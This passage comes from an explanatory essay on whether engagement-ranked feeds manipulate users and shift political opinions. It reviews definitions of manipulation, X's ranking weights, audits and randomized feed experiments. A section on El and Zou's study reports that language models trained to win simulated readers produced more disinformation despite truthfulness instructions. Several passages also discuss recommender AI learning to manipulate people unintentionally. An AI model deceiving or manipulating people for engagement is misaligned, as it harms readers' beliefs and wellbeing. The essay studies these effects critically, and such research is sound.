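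Jessica Pepp and her co-authors build a definition on this kind of explanation in their paper "Manipulative Machines", which the Cardiff University post summarises. They hold that a feature or behaviour manipulates people if it tends to influence them in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, and if this tendency is part of the reason it is present. Their invented example is an Instagram algorithm that learns to show videos urging insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers keep watching because they like the videos, and others because they are appalled but can't look away. The engineer only wanted to show people things that already interested them. Pepp and her co-authors conclude that the algorithm itself literally manipulates these viewers. Daniel's stranger does not manipulate him, because the effect of the stranger's face on people like Daniel is not part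 of the reason it looks that way.

The same condition answers a common objection to definitions without intent, that they count weather and architecture as manipulative. Rain drives people into cafés and a gloomy staircase lowers their mood, both without giving them reasons. But rain does not fall because it fills cafés, and the staircase may be gloomy only because the builder could not afford windows. Some architecture does meet the condition. Suppose a supermarket chain tries out layouts at random, copies whichever sells the most sweets and never asks why it works. If the winning layout puts sweets where tired parents queue, it has spread because of its effect on them. Calling that layout manipulative seems right, since the chain has found by trial and error what a cunning designer would have chosen on purpose.

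A feed has to put something first, but that is a poor defence against a charge of manipulation. Defenders of nudges sometimes make a similar argument about cafeterias, which have to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is on a subway train so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door, and the push isn't excused because some bumping was inevitable. Jones acts deliberately, however, so the example doesn't show that an unplanned ranking manipulates anyone.

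The selection condition handles accidents well but other cases less well. A baby's cry presumably evolved because it gets adults to act before they deliberate, yet few people would call a newborn manipulative. To exclude the cry, one has to explain what bypassing reason means, and philosophers disagree about that. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, for example, work through feeling but do not seem obviously manipulative. The same doubt applies to Nadia's case. If a clip about symptoms worried her into seeing a doctor in time, her worry was a response to a good reason.

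### Four factors and their measurement

Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that possible definitions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, but they do not settle on a definition. One that they consider leaves out intent and counts as manipulation any covert, harmful behaviour that the system had an incentive to perform. They find it somewhat too lax, because a system trying actions at random could meet it once by accident.

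| Account | Nadia, unaware of how the feed works | Nadia, if she knew but couldn't stop | Her neighbour's cookery clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional hidden influence (Susser and co-authors) | No | No | No |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk), if a function counts as an aim | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bypassing reason, and present partly because of it (Pepp and co-authors) | Yes, if worry bypasses her reason | Yes, on the same condition | No |
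| Covert, harmful and incentivised (considered by Carroll and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |

The middle column raises a problem for covertness. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But they also cite a definition of coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable choice, and Nadia can close the app whenever she likes. So neither label fits a person who sees what the feed is doing, objects to it and keeps scrolling.

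Each factor is also hard to measure. Designers can look for incentives with causal diagrams like those of Everitt and colleagues, but it may be unclear whether to treat a person's beliefs, moods and preferences as separate variables. A system may also learn manipulative behaviour without any incentive for it. For example, a language model can learn it by imitating manipulative text from the internet.

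Carroll and colleagues judge intent by whether a system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about a mind. Hal Ashton, one of the four, has proposed a more exact test inspired by criminal law. By this test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Nadia's ranker doesn't intend her anxiety, because the app records her scrolling but not her mood. It comes much closer to intending the extra forty minutes of scrolling, which the app records and the ranker predicts. Researchers can't readily find out what many systems, including language models, foresee, so they can't apply the test to them.

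Zachary Kenton and colleagues propose another test, which is whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose worried people started closing the app. A ranker the engineers had stopped training would go on showing burglaries, while one they retrained every day would soon drop them. The result therefore depends on whether training counts as part of the system, much as a single orchid can't adapt to a change in bees but its descendants can.

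Researchers could measure covertness by asking Nadia whether the feed is changing her mood, but she may be mistaken, and the question may prompt her to say yes. They could instead test how well she understands the system, for instance by having her predict what it will show, but even its engineers might do badly on that test. It is also unclear what she would have to be unaware of for the influence to count as covert. She might know that a ranker exists, and even what it maximises, without knowing that it has come to favour posts about burglaries.

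Whether the app harms Nadia depends on how she would have fared otherwise. She may be calmer than she would be on a rival's app but more anxious than with no app at all. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how much time they want to spend on a platform, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of any change in themselves. That relies less on an outsider's idea of what is good for Nadia, though the company has a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers. Manipulation may not require harm. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia, and people can regard that as both beneficial and manipulative.

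Given these gaps, Carroll and colleagues conclude that nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it. They recommend taking precautions without waiting for certainty.

### Intent in the system, the firm and outsiders

Nobody at Nadia's company knew what the ranker was doing. Suppose an analyst now reports that alarming clips increase both anxiety and scrolling, and the managers leave the ranker alone. The code has not changed, but Baron's mixture of aim and recklessness now describes the managers rather well. Even before the report, one could have criticised them for not checking. Pepp and her co-authors say that companies should take appropriate precautions before releasing such algorithms, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible even when people talk of a system's intent.

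A firm can also have a political aim that its software lacks. Voting for a certain candidate is one of the target behaviours that the Stanford Encyclopedia's imagined algorithm might increase. If the owner of Nadia's feed replaced scrolling with that target, the owner would have a political intent, but the ranker still would not. It would keep trying variations and keeping the ones that worked, as it did before.

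Outsiders can also supply the intent. The philosopher Joel Rudinow describes a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward and pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The psychiatrist on duty isn't fooled, but her hospital's rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. The man gets what he wants by exploiting rules that have no intentions. A political campaign can similarly exploit a feed that it discovers promotes alarming posts, by making frightening clips about its opponents.

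Klenk gives the example of Marianne, a moderate Republican who believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion. She knows that the more radical people she follows are trying to provoke her, but she still comes to resent the media and the Left. The political intent belongs to the people who write the posts, and Klenk treats whether the algorithm also manipulates her as a further question. An audit could correctly find that a ranking algorithm has no political objective, but investigators would need evidence about the people involved to learn why managers kept it, or who made the content and for what purpose.

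## What does a feed ranked for engagement show, and what do its suppliers produce?

An auditor who searches a ranking algorithm for a political objective may find only weights for likes, replies and other actions. Those weights strongly influence what people see, which in turn affects what publishers, politicians and ordinary users think is worth posting.

### How a ranker scores a post

A ranker of this kind first gathers candidate posts. For each one, it predicts the probability that this viewer will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and sorts the posts by score.

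Suppose only likes and replies count, and the feed has two posts to rank: a photo of a friend's new kitchen and a stranger's rant about people who spend money on kitchens. The model gives the photo a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. It gives the rant a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply, because some people who would never like the rant would argue with it. If both weights are 1, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and the rant scores 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09, so the photo comes first. If the engineers raise the weight on replies to 10, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and the rant scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54, so the rant comes first.

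The rant ranks above the kitchen post once the feed weights a reply at more than one and a half likes. Engineers could give replies that much weight to encourage conversation, without considering rants.

X (formerly Twitter) publishes code for its "For You" feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) covers a release in January 2026, when X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to release the code again every four weeks. In notes added in May, X (2026) says the feed combines posts from accounts the viewer follows with posts from elsewhere and ranks them together. X says each post's final score is a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities, as in the kitchen example.

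In *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the website JOPR gives an unofficial reading of a recent version, made with the help of AI. According to this reading, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts and makes about sixty predictions for each, including the chances that the viewer will copy the link, mute the author or report the post, and how many seconds the viewer will spend on it. The model learns to make these predictions from data, but the weights are fixed numbers in a configuration file. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply 5, the same one-to-ten ratio as in the example. With these weights, post A would score 0.10 and post B 0.27.

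A report has a weight of −234. JOPR explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities and that reports are rare, so some people were mistaken to conclude that one report cancels out 468 likes. The negative weight can still matter. If the model predicted a one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer would report the rant, the rant's score would fall by 0.234 to 0.036, well below the kitchen's.

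X also multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the account, and lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts. If the author and the viewer follow each other, it raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for the author's original posts. If post A comes from such an author, it scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 and ranks first again, because the stranger's rant drops to about 0.20.

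Published weights go out of date quickly. When Twitter first released its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that platforms often adjust such weights, and that Twitter had already updated its file once. Researchers also have to look at real feeds to find out which posts rank highest, since that depends on how people react as well as on the weights.

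### An audit of Twitter's feed

A feed may be full of angry posts because its user follows angry people. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) designed an audit to separate the ranker's choices from the user's. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranker would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, which a reverse chronological feed would have shown.

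The participants then read both sets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the emotions its author expressed, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how partisan it was, whether it expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, and how it made them feel about each side.

The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one in standard deviations, which measure how much an outcome varied within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 is a large one.

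| Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

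The effect is clearest for anger. In an earlier write-up of the same audit, 62 per cent of the political tweets in the engagement feed expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed. The ranker therefore increased the share of angry political tweets people saw, but most political tweets from accounts they had chosen to follow were already angry.

In the engagement feed, the share of political tweets from the reader's opponents rose from 11 to 16 per cent, while the share from the reader's own side rose only from 48 to 50 per cent. This goes against the common idea that ranking algorithms show people only views they agree with, though it is less encouraging if the opponents' tweets that people see are the ones that annoy them most.

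Milli and colleagues expected the engagement feed to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies choose between rankers partly by whether users come back. Readers did report slightly more happiness, but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety. Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed than with the chronological one. In the audit, however, people wanted the engagement feed's tweets only slightly more than the chronological feed's overall, and they wanted its political tweets less.

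The researchers then built a feed from users' stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want them, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and was less partisan and hostile.

However, almost all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common, apparently because readers disliked them less than attacks on their own side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed.

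In a variation of the method, the researchers broke ties between tweets with the same score by favouring those without hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced the hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side. The researchers had very few tweets to choose from, since the engagement ranker had picked about half of the twenty. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts by the reader's opponents.

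The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because the ranker had already influenced which accounts people found and followed, and which tweets they thought worth writing. If people had already started writing angrier tweets to suit the ranker, the comparison would understate the ranker's total effect.

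### Replies that signal disagreement

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined what people care about in general, rather than which individual tweets they want to read. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American X users, who reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and the researchers measured which of those posts X was more likely to promote into the For You feed.

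The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking implied by the posts. A correlation of 1 would mean the two orders matched, and −1 would mean one reversed the other. For all the posts from followed accounts, the average correlation was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values. For the values that X promoted, it was −0.15, so the ranker tended to select posts that matched people's values less well than the full set of posts did.

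The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans and again about −0.2 for Democrats. These correlations are weak, and many users would not notice them. The participants did sense the partisan gap but underestimated the mismatch.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked and reposted tended to match their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded actions, but in the 2023 code a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Someone who replies to call a post disgraceful may therefore see more posts like it, and reply to those as well.

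This explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not test it experimentally. They also had little data on individual behaviour, with only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. The summary in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the findings with its claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most of the engagements in the paper were likes and reposts, which went mainly to posts that users agreed with.

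Nikita Bier, a former head of product at X, has since supported part of the explanation. In an August 2026 post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts designed to make people angry) and that the company had known about it. He said X had given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July, and that this had greatly reduced the problem.

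The adjustment JOPR found in the code seems to be the same one, though it is smaller than Bier's description suggests. It adds 15 to the weight of 5, so the predicted chance that the viewer will reply to a friend's original post counts four times as much as before. Bier's claim about the result still needs an independent check, but the kitchen example showed that a change of this size can be enough to move a friend's post above a stranger's rant.

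### What readers favour without a ranker

A ranker that predicts engagement can only promote what people engage with, so some of the pattern should appear even without one. In *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025) analysed every post from January 2024 that linked to a news site on seven platforms, more than 10 million posts in total. The platforms included X, LinkedIn, Truth Social (whose users lean right) and Mastodon (which does not rank posts by engagement). Fact-checkers, journalists and academics had rated the quality of the news sites.

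The researchers compared each user's posts with other posts by the same user, so a large following could not distort the results. On all seven platforms, users' links to low-quality sites received more likes and reshares on average than their links to high-quality ones. The difference between the lowest and highest quality was about 7 per cent. High-quality news still received far more engagement in total, because people shared much more of it.

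The pattern also appears on Mastodon, so engagement ranking can't be its only cause. An engagement ranker could still magnify it by showing the more engaging links to more people. Data from X, the only platform that provided view counts, suggest this effect was limited. Low-quality links also received more views, but the relationship between quality and views was only a fifth as strong as the one between quality and engagement.

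The effect of political leaning, by contrast, varied by platform. Conservative and liberal news each did better on platforms where most of the news shared its leaning. The same objective can therefore favour different politics on different platforms. A separate experiment on X, which also measured effects on opinions, found that the algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets, according to a Nature Asia summary (2026).

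These studies compare posts that differ in many ways, so they can't show that hostility itself holds attention. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three co-authors tested this more directly by removing hostile content, in an experiment that one of them describes in ProMarket. In the summer of 2022, 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group of them, it hid posts and comments for six weeks if software predicted that at least two in ten people would find the content rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

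People who saw less of this material spent about 9 per cent less time a day on Facebook, and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. Across the three platforms, a combined index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, a very small effect. Some of the lost time went to other social media, such as Reddit. If one platform removed hostile posts and its competitors did not, it would therefore lose some of its users' time to them.

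The participants' own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid anything they wrote. Hostility thus seems to spread partly through ordinary users who imitate or answer what they see. The platforms' algorithms still selected as much toxic content for the participants as before, even after six weeks of changed behaviour.

### Why people click on things they don't want

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have proposed a model in which someone can click on quarrels and still be sincere when she says she doesn't want to see them. It divides a user into two decision-makers, an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2. System 2 weighs whether more viewing is worth the time, but system 1 sometimes carries on before system 2 has decided. Economists, by contrast, often trust behaviour more than words, because people who fill in questionnaires may try to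 look good. On that view, someone who clicks on quarrels wants to see them, whatever she says.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why a company can't infer satisfaction from viewing. Suppose a viewer would be glad to have watched the first five clips in a session, each worth 1 to her after allowing for her time, but every later clip is worth −1. After the fifth clip and each later one, she watches another on impulse with probability *p* and otherwise stops. On average she watches *p*/(1 − *p*) clips too many.

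If *p* is 0.5, she watches one extra clip, for a total of six, and the session is worth 5 − 1 = 4. If the company makes the clips harder to leave, so that *p* rises to 0.9, she watches nine extra clips, for a total of 14. The session is then worth 5 − 9 = −4, and she would have been better off not opening the app. If the company instead leaves *p* at 0.5 and finds ten clips she values rather than five, she watches 11 clips and the session is worth 10 − 1 = 9. Both changes increase viewing, but a company that counts only clips would prefer the first, which harms her, because it produces 14 views rather than 11.

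She might eventually learn what happens when she opens the app, and delete it. Retention would then reveal something that viewing time had not. In the 2023 preprint of their audit, Milli and colleagues mention that the model suggests ways for platforms to find out whether they are catering too much to system 1. Retention is an imperfect check, though, because she may also open the app on impulse.

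*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports a similar conflict in an experiment on recommendations. People who received recommendations for what they actually wanted were more likely to choose them, and enjoyed them more, than people who received recommendations for what they ideally wanted. But the first group felt that their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

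Unwanted engagement may come from curiosity as well as impulse. In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and his co-authors found that more toxic posts made people 18 per cent more likely to open the comments, which the ProMarket article attributes to curiosity. Some of the toxic posts also left people worse off, as measured by how much money they would want for reading similar posts again.

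A reply may also be deliberate. Someone who takes ten minutes to correct a false claim about vaccines may be glad she did and still not want to see more false claims. Her reply came from system 2, and the error is to treat it as a request for more such claims. To avoid this error, a company would have to distinguish between kinds of replies, whereas to address impulsive use it would have to make stopping easier.

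Milli and colleagues' stated-preference feed still contained tweets attacking the other side, which is evidence that some people want hostile content even on reflection. A ranker that perfectly followed people's considered wishes would therefore still show some of them a good deal of angry content.

### Facebook's changes and the people who post there

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented the change as a way to strengthen relationships and improve people's well-being. The feed would show more posts that started conversations between friends and family, and fewer from publishers and other public pages. Facebook also had a commercial reason, since comments, likes and reshares had been declining.

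The Wall Street Journal described the results in September 2021, using internal documents. Facebook's points system gave 1 point to a like, 5 to an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 to a significant comment, and adjusted the score for how closely the people were connected. An angry argument under a news story could earn as many points as a conversation between old friends, and publishers could probably provoke one more easily.

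According to the newspaper, Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change. Several European parties told Facebook they worried about the effect on democracy.

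This is a clear example of the adaptation route. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party has an obvious reason to blame Facebook for its negative campaigning. But the parties had little to gain from admitting that they had changed their output to suit the ranker, so that part of their account is more believable.

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) analyses 193 million posts published between 2012 and 2023 on a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. Political posts made up about 18 per cent of what an average user could have seen from these sources. For each of three changes to Facebook's ranking, the researchers used the trend before the change to forecast what would have happened without it, and compared the forecast with what did happen.

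The 2018 change had the largest effect on the share of political posts, which was 15.5 per cent higher than forecast in the first year and 22.1 per cent higher by the fourth. These are relative increases, so the first would raise a share of 18 per cent to about 21. The number of political posts hardly changed, so there must have been fewer other posts than forecast.

The other two changes had weaker effects. In 2016, Facebook began to favour posts from friends and family. The number of political posts from pages and groups rose by 4.2 per cent in the first year, but their share did not clearly rise until after the second year. In 2021, Facebook tried to reduce political and civic content directly. The number of political posts fell by about half a per cent, and their share did not change significantly. The political share therefore shifted much more after the change meant to encourage conversation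 than after the 2021 change, which targeted political content.

Zaman and colleagues suggest that the 2018 ranking filtered out non-political posts that attracted little engagement but kept political posts because they provoke discussion. This explanation does not quite fit their data, which record what pages and groups published whether or not it appeared in anyone's feed, so a ranking change could not remove a post from the data. If the 2018 change caused the shift, pages probably adapted to it by publishing fewer non-political posts, perhaps because those posts no longer reached many people.

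The forecasts also have no comparison group of pages that Facebook left alone. The four years after January 2018 included a pandemic and a presidential election, either of which could have changed what American pages posted, so the first-year figure is better evidence than the fourth-year figure. The study can't confirm the Polish story either, because it counts political posts without measuring how negative they are, so a party's shift from promises to insults wouldn't show up in the results.

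### Language models that compete for an audience

The Polish party's staff had to notice what worked and decide to do more of it. A company could now automate that by training a language model on the audience's reactions. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* for sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

For the social media task, a model wrote competing posts about the same news article. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 readers with different personalities, who compared the posts and explained their preferences. El and Zou trained the writing model to imitate the posts that won a majority. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. They then used GPT-4o to check posts about new articles for disinformation and other problems.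 The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

The result that has attracted most attention is a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement alongside a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, both from Qwen with text feedback. The engagement gain means that simulated readers, choosing between two posts, preferred the trained model's post to the original model's in about 57.5 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would be a tie. It does not measure clicks or time spent. The share of posts containing disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, but more than 95 per cent of posts still passed the check.

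Llama's disinformation, by contrast, fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent after the same training, even though its posts also won more often. Competition for an audience therefore does not always make a model less truthful. Across the five kinds of problem that El and Zou measured, text feedback made things worse in nine of ten cases, all except Llama's disinformation. Most of the increases were much smaller than Qwen's rise in disinformation. Misleading claims in Llama's sales pitches, for example, rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent.

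One of the false posts was about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The source article reported at least 78 deaths, but the trained model wrote that the bomb had killed 80. The simulated readers saw only the competing posts and not the article, so they could not catch the error. Training could reward a false detail that made a post more vivid, and would penalise it only if the readers found it implausible.

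Like the simulated readers, many real readers don't check the source, but they may hear the correct figure elsewhere, stop trusting the account and unfollow it. They also get bored when every post uses the same trick. The simulated readers chose between two posts and had no continuing relationship with the author, so the experiment can't show whether lying would benefit an author over months. It also left out competitors who correct false claims and any ranker that decides who sees the posts.

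The readers' tastes are another weak point, because they came from a language model. The training will exploit whatever GPT-4o-mini tends to prefer, even if people don't share the preference. El and Zou tested this with human participants, but only for Llama's sales pitches. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, so some of what the model had learned from simulated customers worked on real ones. They didn't ask people to choose between the social media posts, where the disinformation had nearly tripled.

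## Do engagement-ranked feeds change political opinions?

A ranker can fill a feed with angrier posts without changing what its readers believe. They may scroll past the posts or already agree with them. Comparing heavy users of a feed with everyone else can't show whether the feed changed anyone's opinions, because people with strong opinions may use feeds more. Researchers have therefore assigned people to different feeds at random and then asked them about politics.

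### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

During the 2020 US presidential election, a group of academics ran several such experiments with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their feeds and surveyed them up to five times. From 24 September to 23 December, some participants kept the ordinary feed and others got an altered one.

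Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw more from politically moderate friends, and uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The chronological feed did not significantly change users' political knowledge, how far apart they were on the issues, or how much they disliked the other political side (affective polarisation).

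A second experiment had about 23,000 participants, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). It removed reshared posts from some participants' Facebook feeds, and those participants then saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. Iyer reports no significant difference in polarisation, but some evidence that people whose feeds had no reshares knew less about the news.

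*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the third experiment, which tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. For some of the 23,377 participants, Facebook moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed. Such posts made up 36.2 per cent of what these people saw, against 53.7 per cent in the control group. Most of the posts that replaced them came from politically neutral sources rather than from the other side. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

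Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, but not smaller ones. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

### The dispute over emergency changes

While the experiments were running, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ordinary feed around the election. They were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes.

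Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track views of news from more than a thousand outlets. From election day, 3 November, the share of views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent and stayed low until March. This period includes the last 51 of the trial's 91 days.

The drop matters most for the trial's finding that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the algorithmic feed 59. If the emergency changes had removed 24 per cent of such posts from the algorithmic feed throughout the trial, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, and the gap would shrink from 41 per cent to 22. This estimate is rough, because the changes covered only part of the trial and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. A surge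 of election misinformation could also have hidden some of the changes' effect.

Bagchi and colleagues showed that the trial compared the chronological feed with an unusually restrained algorithm. They did not measure opinions, so they did not overturn the finding that opinions stayed the same. The editors of *Science*, which published the original paper, wrote that the emergency measures may have swayed its conclusions, according to a newspaper report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

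Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. The later argument was largely about independence. González-Bailón and Lazer, who had both worked on the Meta project, published *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (2025), in which they rejected the claim that such research had given industry partners control over the coding of variables. Their critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* that none of the original publications had explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

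Both sides can be right, because the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication, but these safeguards did not give the academics control over the feed. Michael Wagner, the collaboration's outside observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

### Switching X's algorithm on

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues avoided this problem by working without the company. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and the algorithmic "For you" feed. Through the polling firm YouGov, the researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965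 people who completed the final survey, about 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent used the chronological one. This let the researchers measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off, whereas the Meta trial only switched it off.

Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with more conservative opinions than those who stayed. Their policy priorities moved by 0.11 standard deviations, and their views of the criminal investigations into Donald Trump by 0.08. On the war in Ukraine, they moved 0.12 towards the Kremlin's position. An index of all these questions moved by 0.12, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21, so the effect could be much smaller or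 larger than estimated. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations.

People changed their minds about particular issues, but they did not become more Republican or dislike the other side more, according to a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation. The changes seem to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views stayed much the same, but the sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

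For the 3,759 people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The table gives the raw percentages for all four groups.

| Outcome (%) | Stayed on chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
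| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

After seven weeks, the people who had switched the algorithm on looked much like those who had been using it all along. This would be expected if the algorithm has most of its effect early and the effect then lasts. The resemblance could also be a coincidence, because people had chosen their original feeds, and those who chose the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to be white.

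### Why switching it off did not reverse the effect

Suppose a man on the chronological feed follows no political accounts. He switches to the algorithmic feed, which shows him posts by an activist he has never heard of, and he follows her. If he then goes back to the chronological feed, he will still see her posts because he follows her. An experiment that began after he followed her would find that switching the algorithm off made little difference.

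Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of this in the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Switching the algorithm on led people to follow more conservative political activists but not more liberal ones, while switching it off had no significant effect on whom they followed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had kept it off.

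This is a better explanation of why an effect might last than of the whole effect. Only 556 people in the switch-on comparison shared their account names, and the difference in how many followed any conservative account amounts to about ten people. The percentage who changed their opinions was also larger than the percentage who started following a conservative account, so some of the shift probably came directly from posts in the algorithmic feed. The researchers also did not turn the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people. They inferred that the effect lasts from people who had already been using the algorithmic feed for a long time.

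People who choose a chronological feed might also respond differently to the algorithm, for instance because they care more about controlling what they see. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality.

Experiments in which people leave a platform offer some support for the explanation, since leaving removes the followed accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation lowered participants' reported net votes for Trump, although the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform also removes friends, news and advertisements, so these effects may not come from losing the followed accounts.

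### Engagement or the owner's politics?

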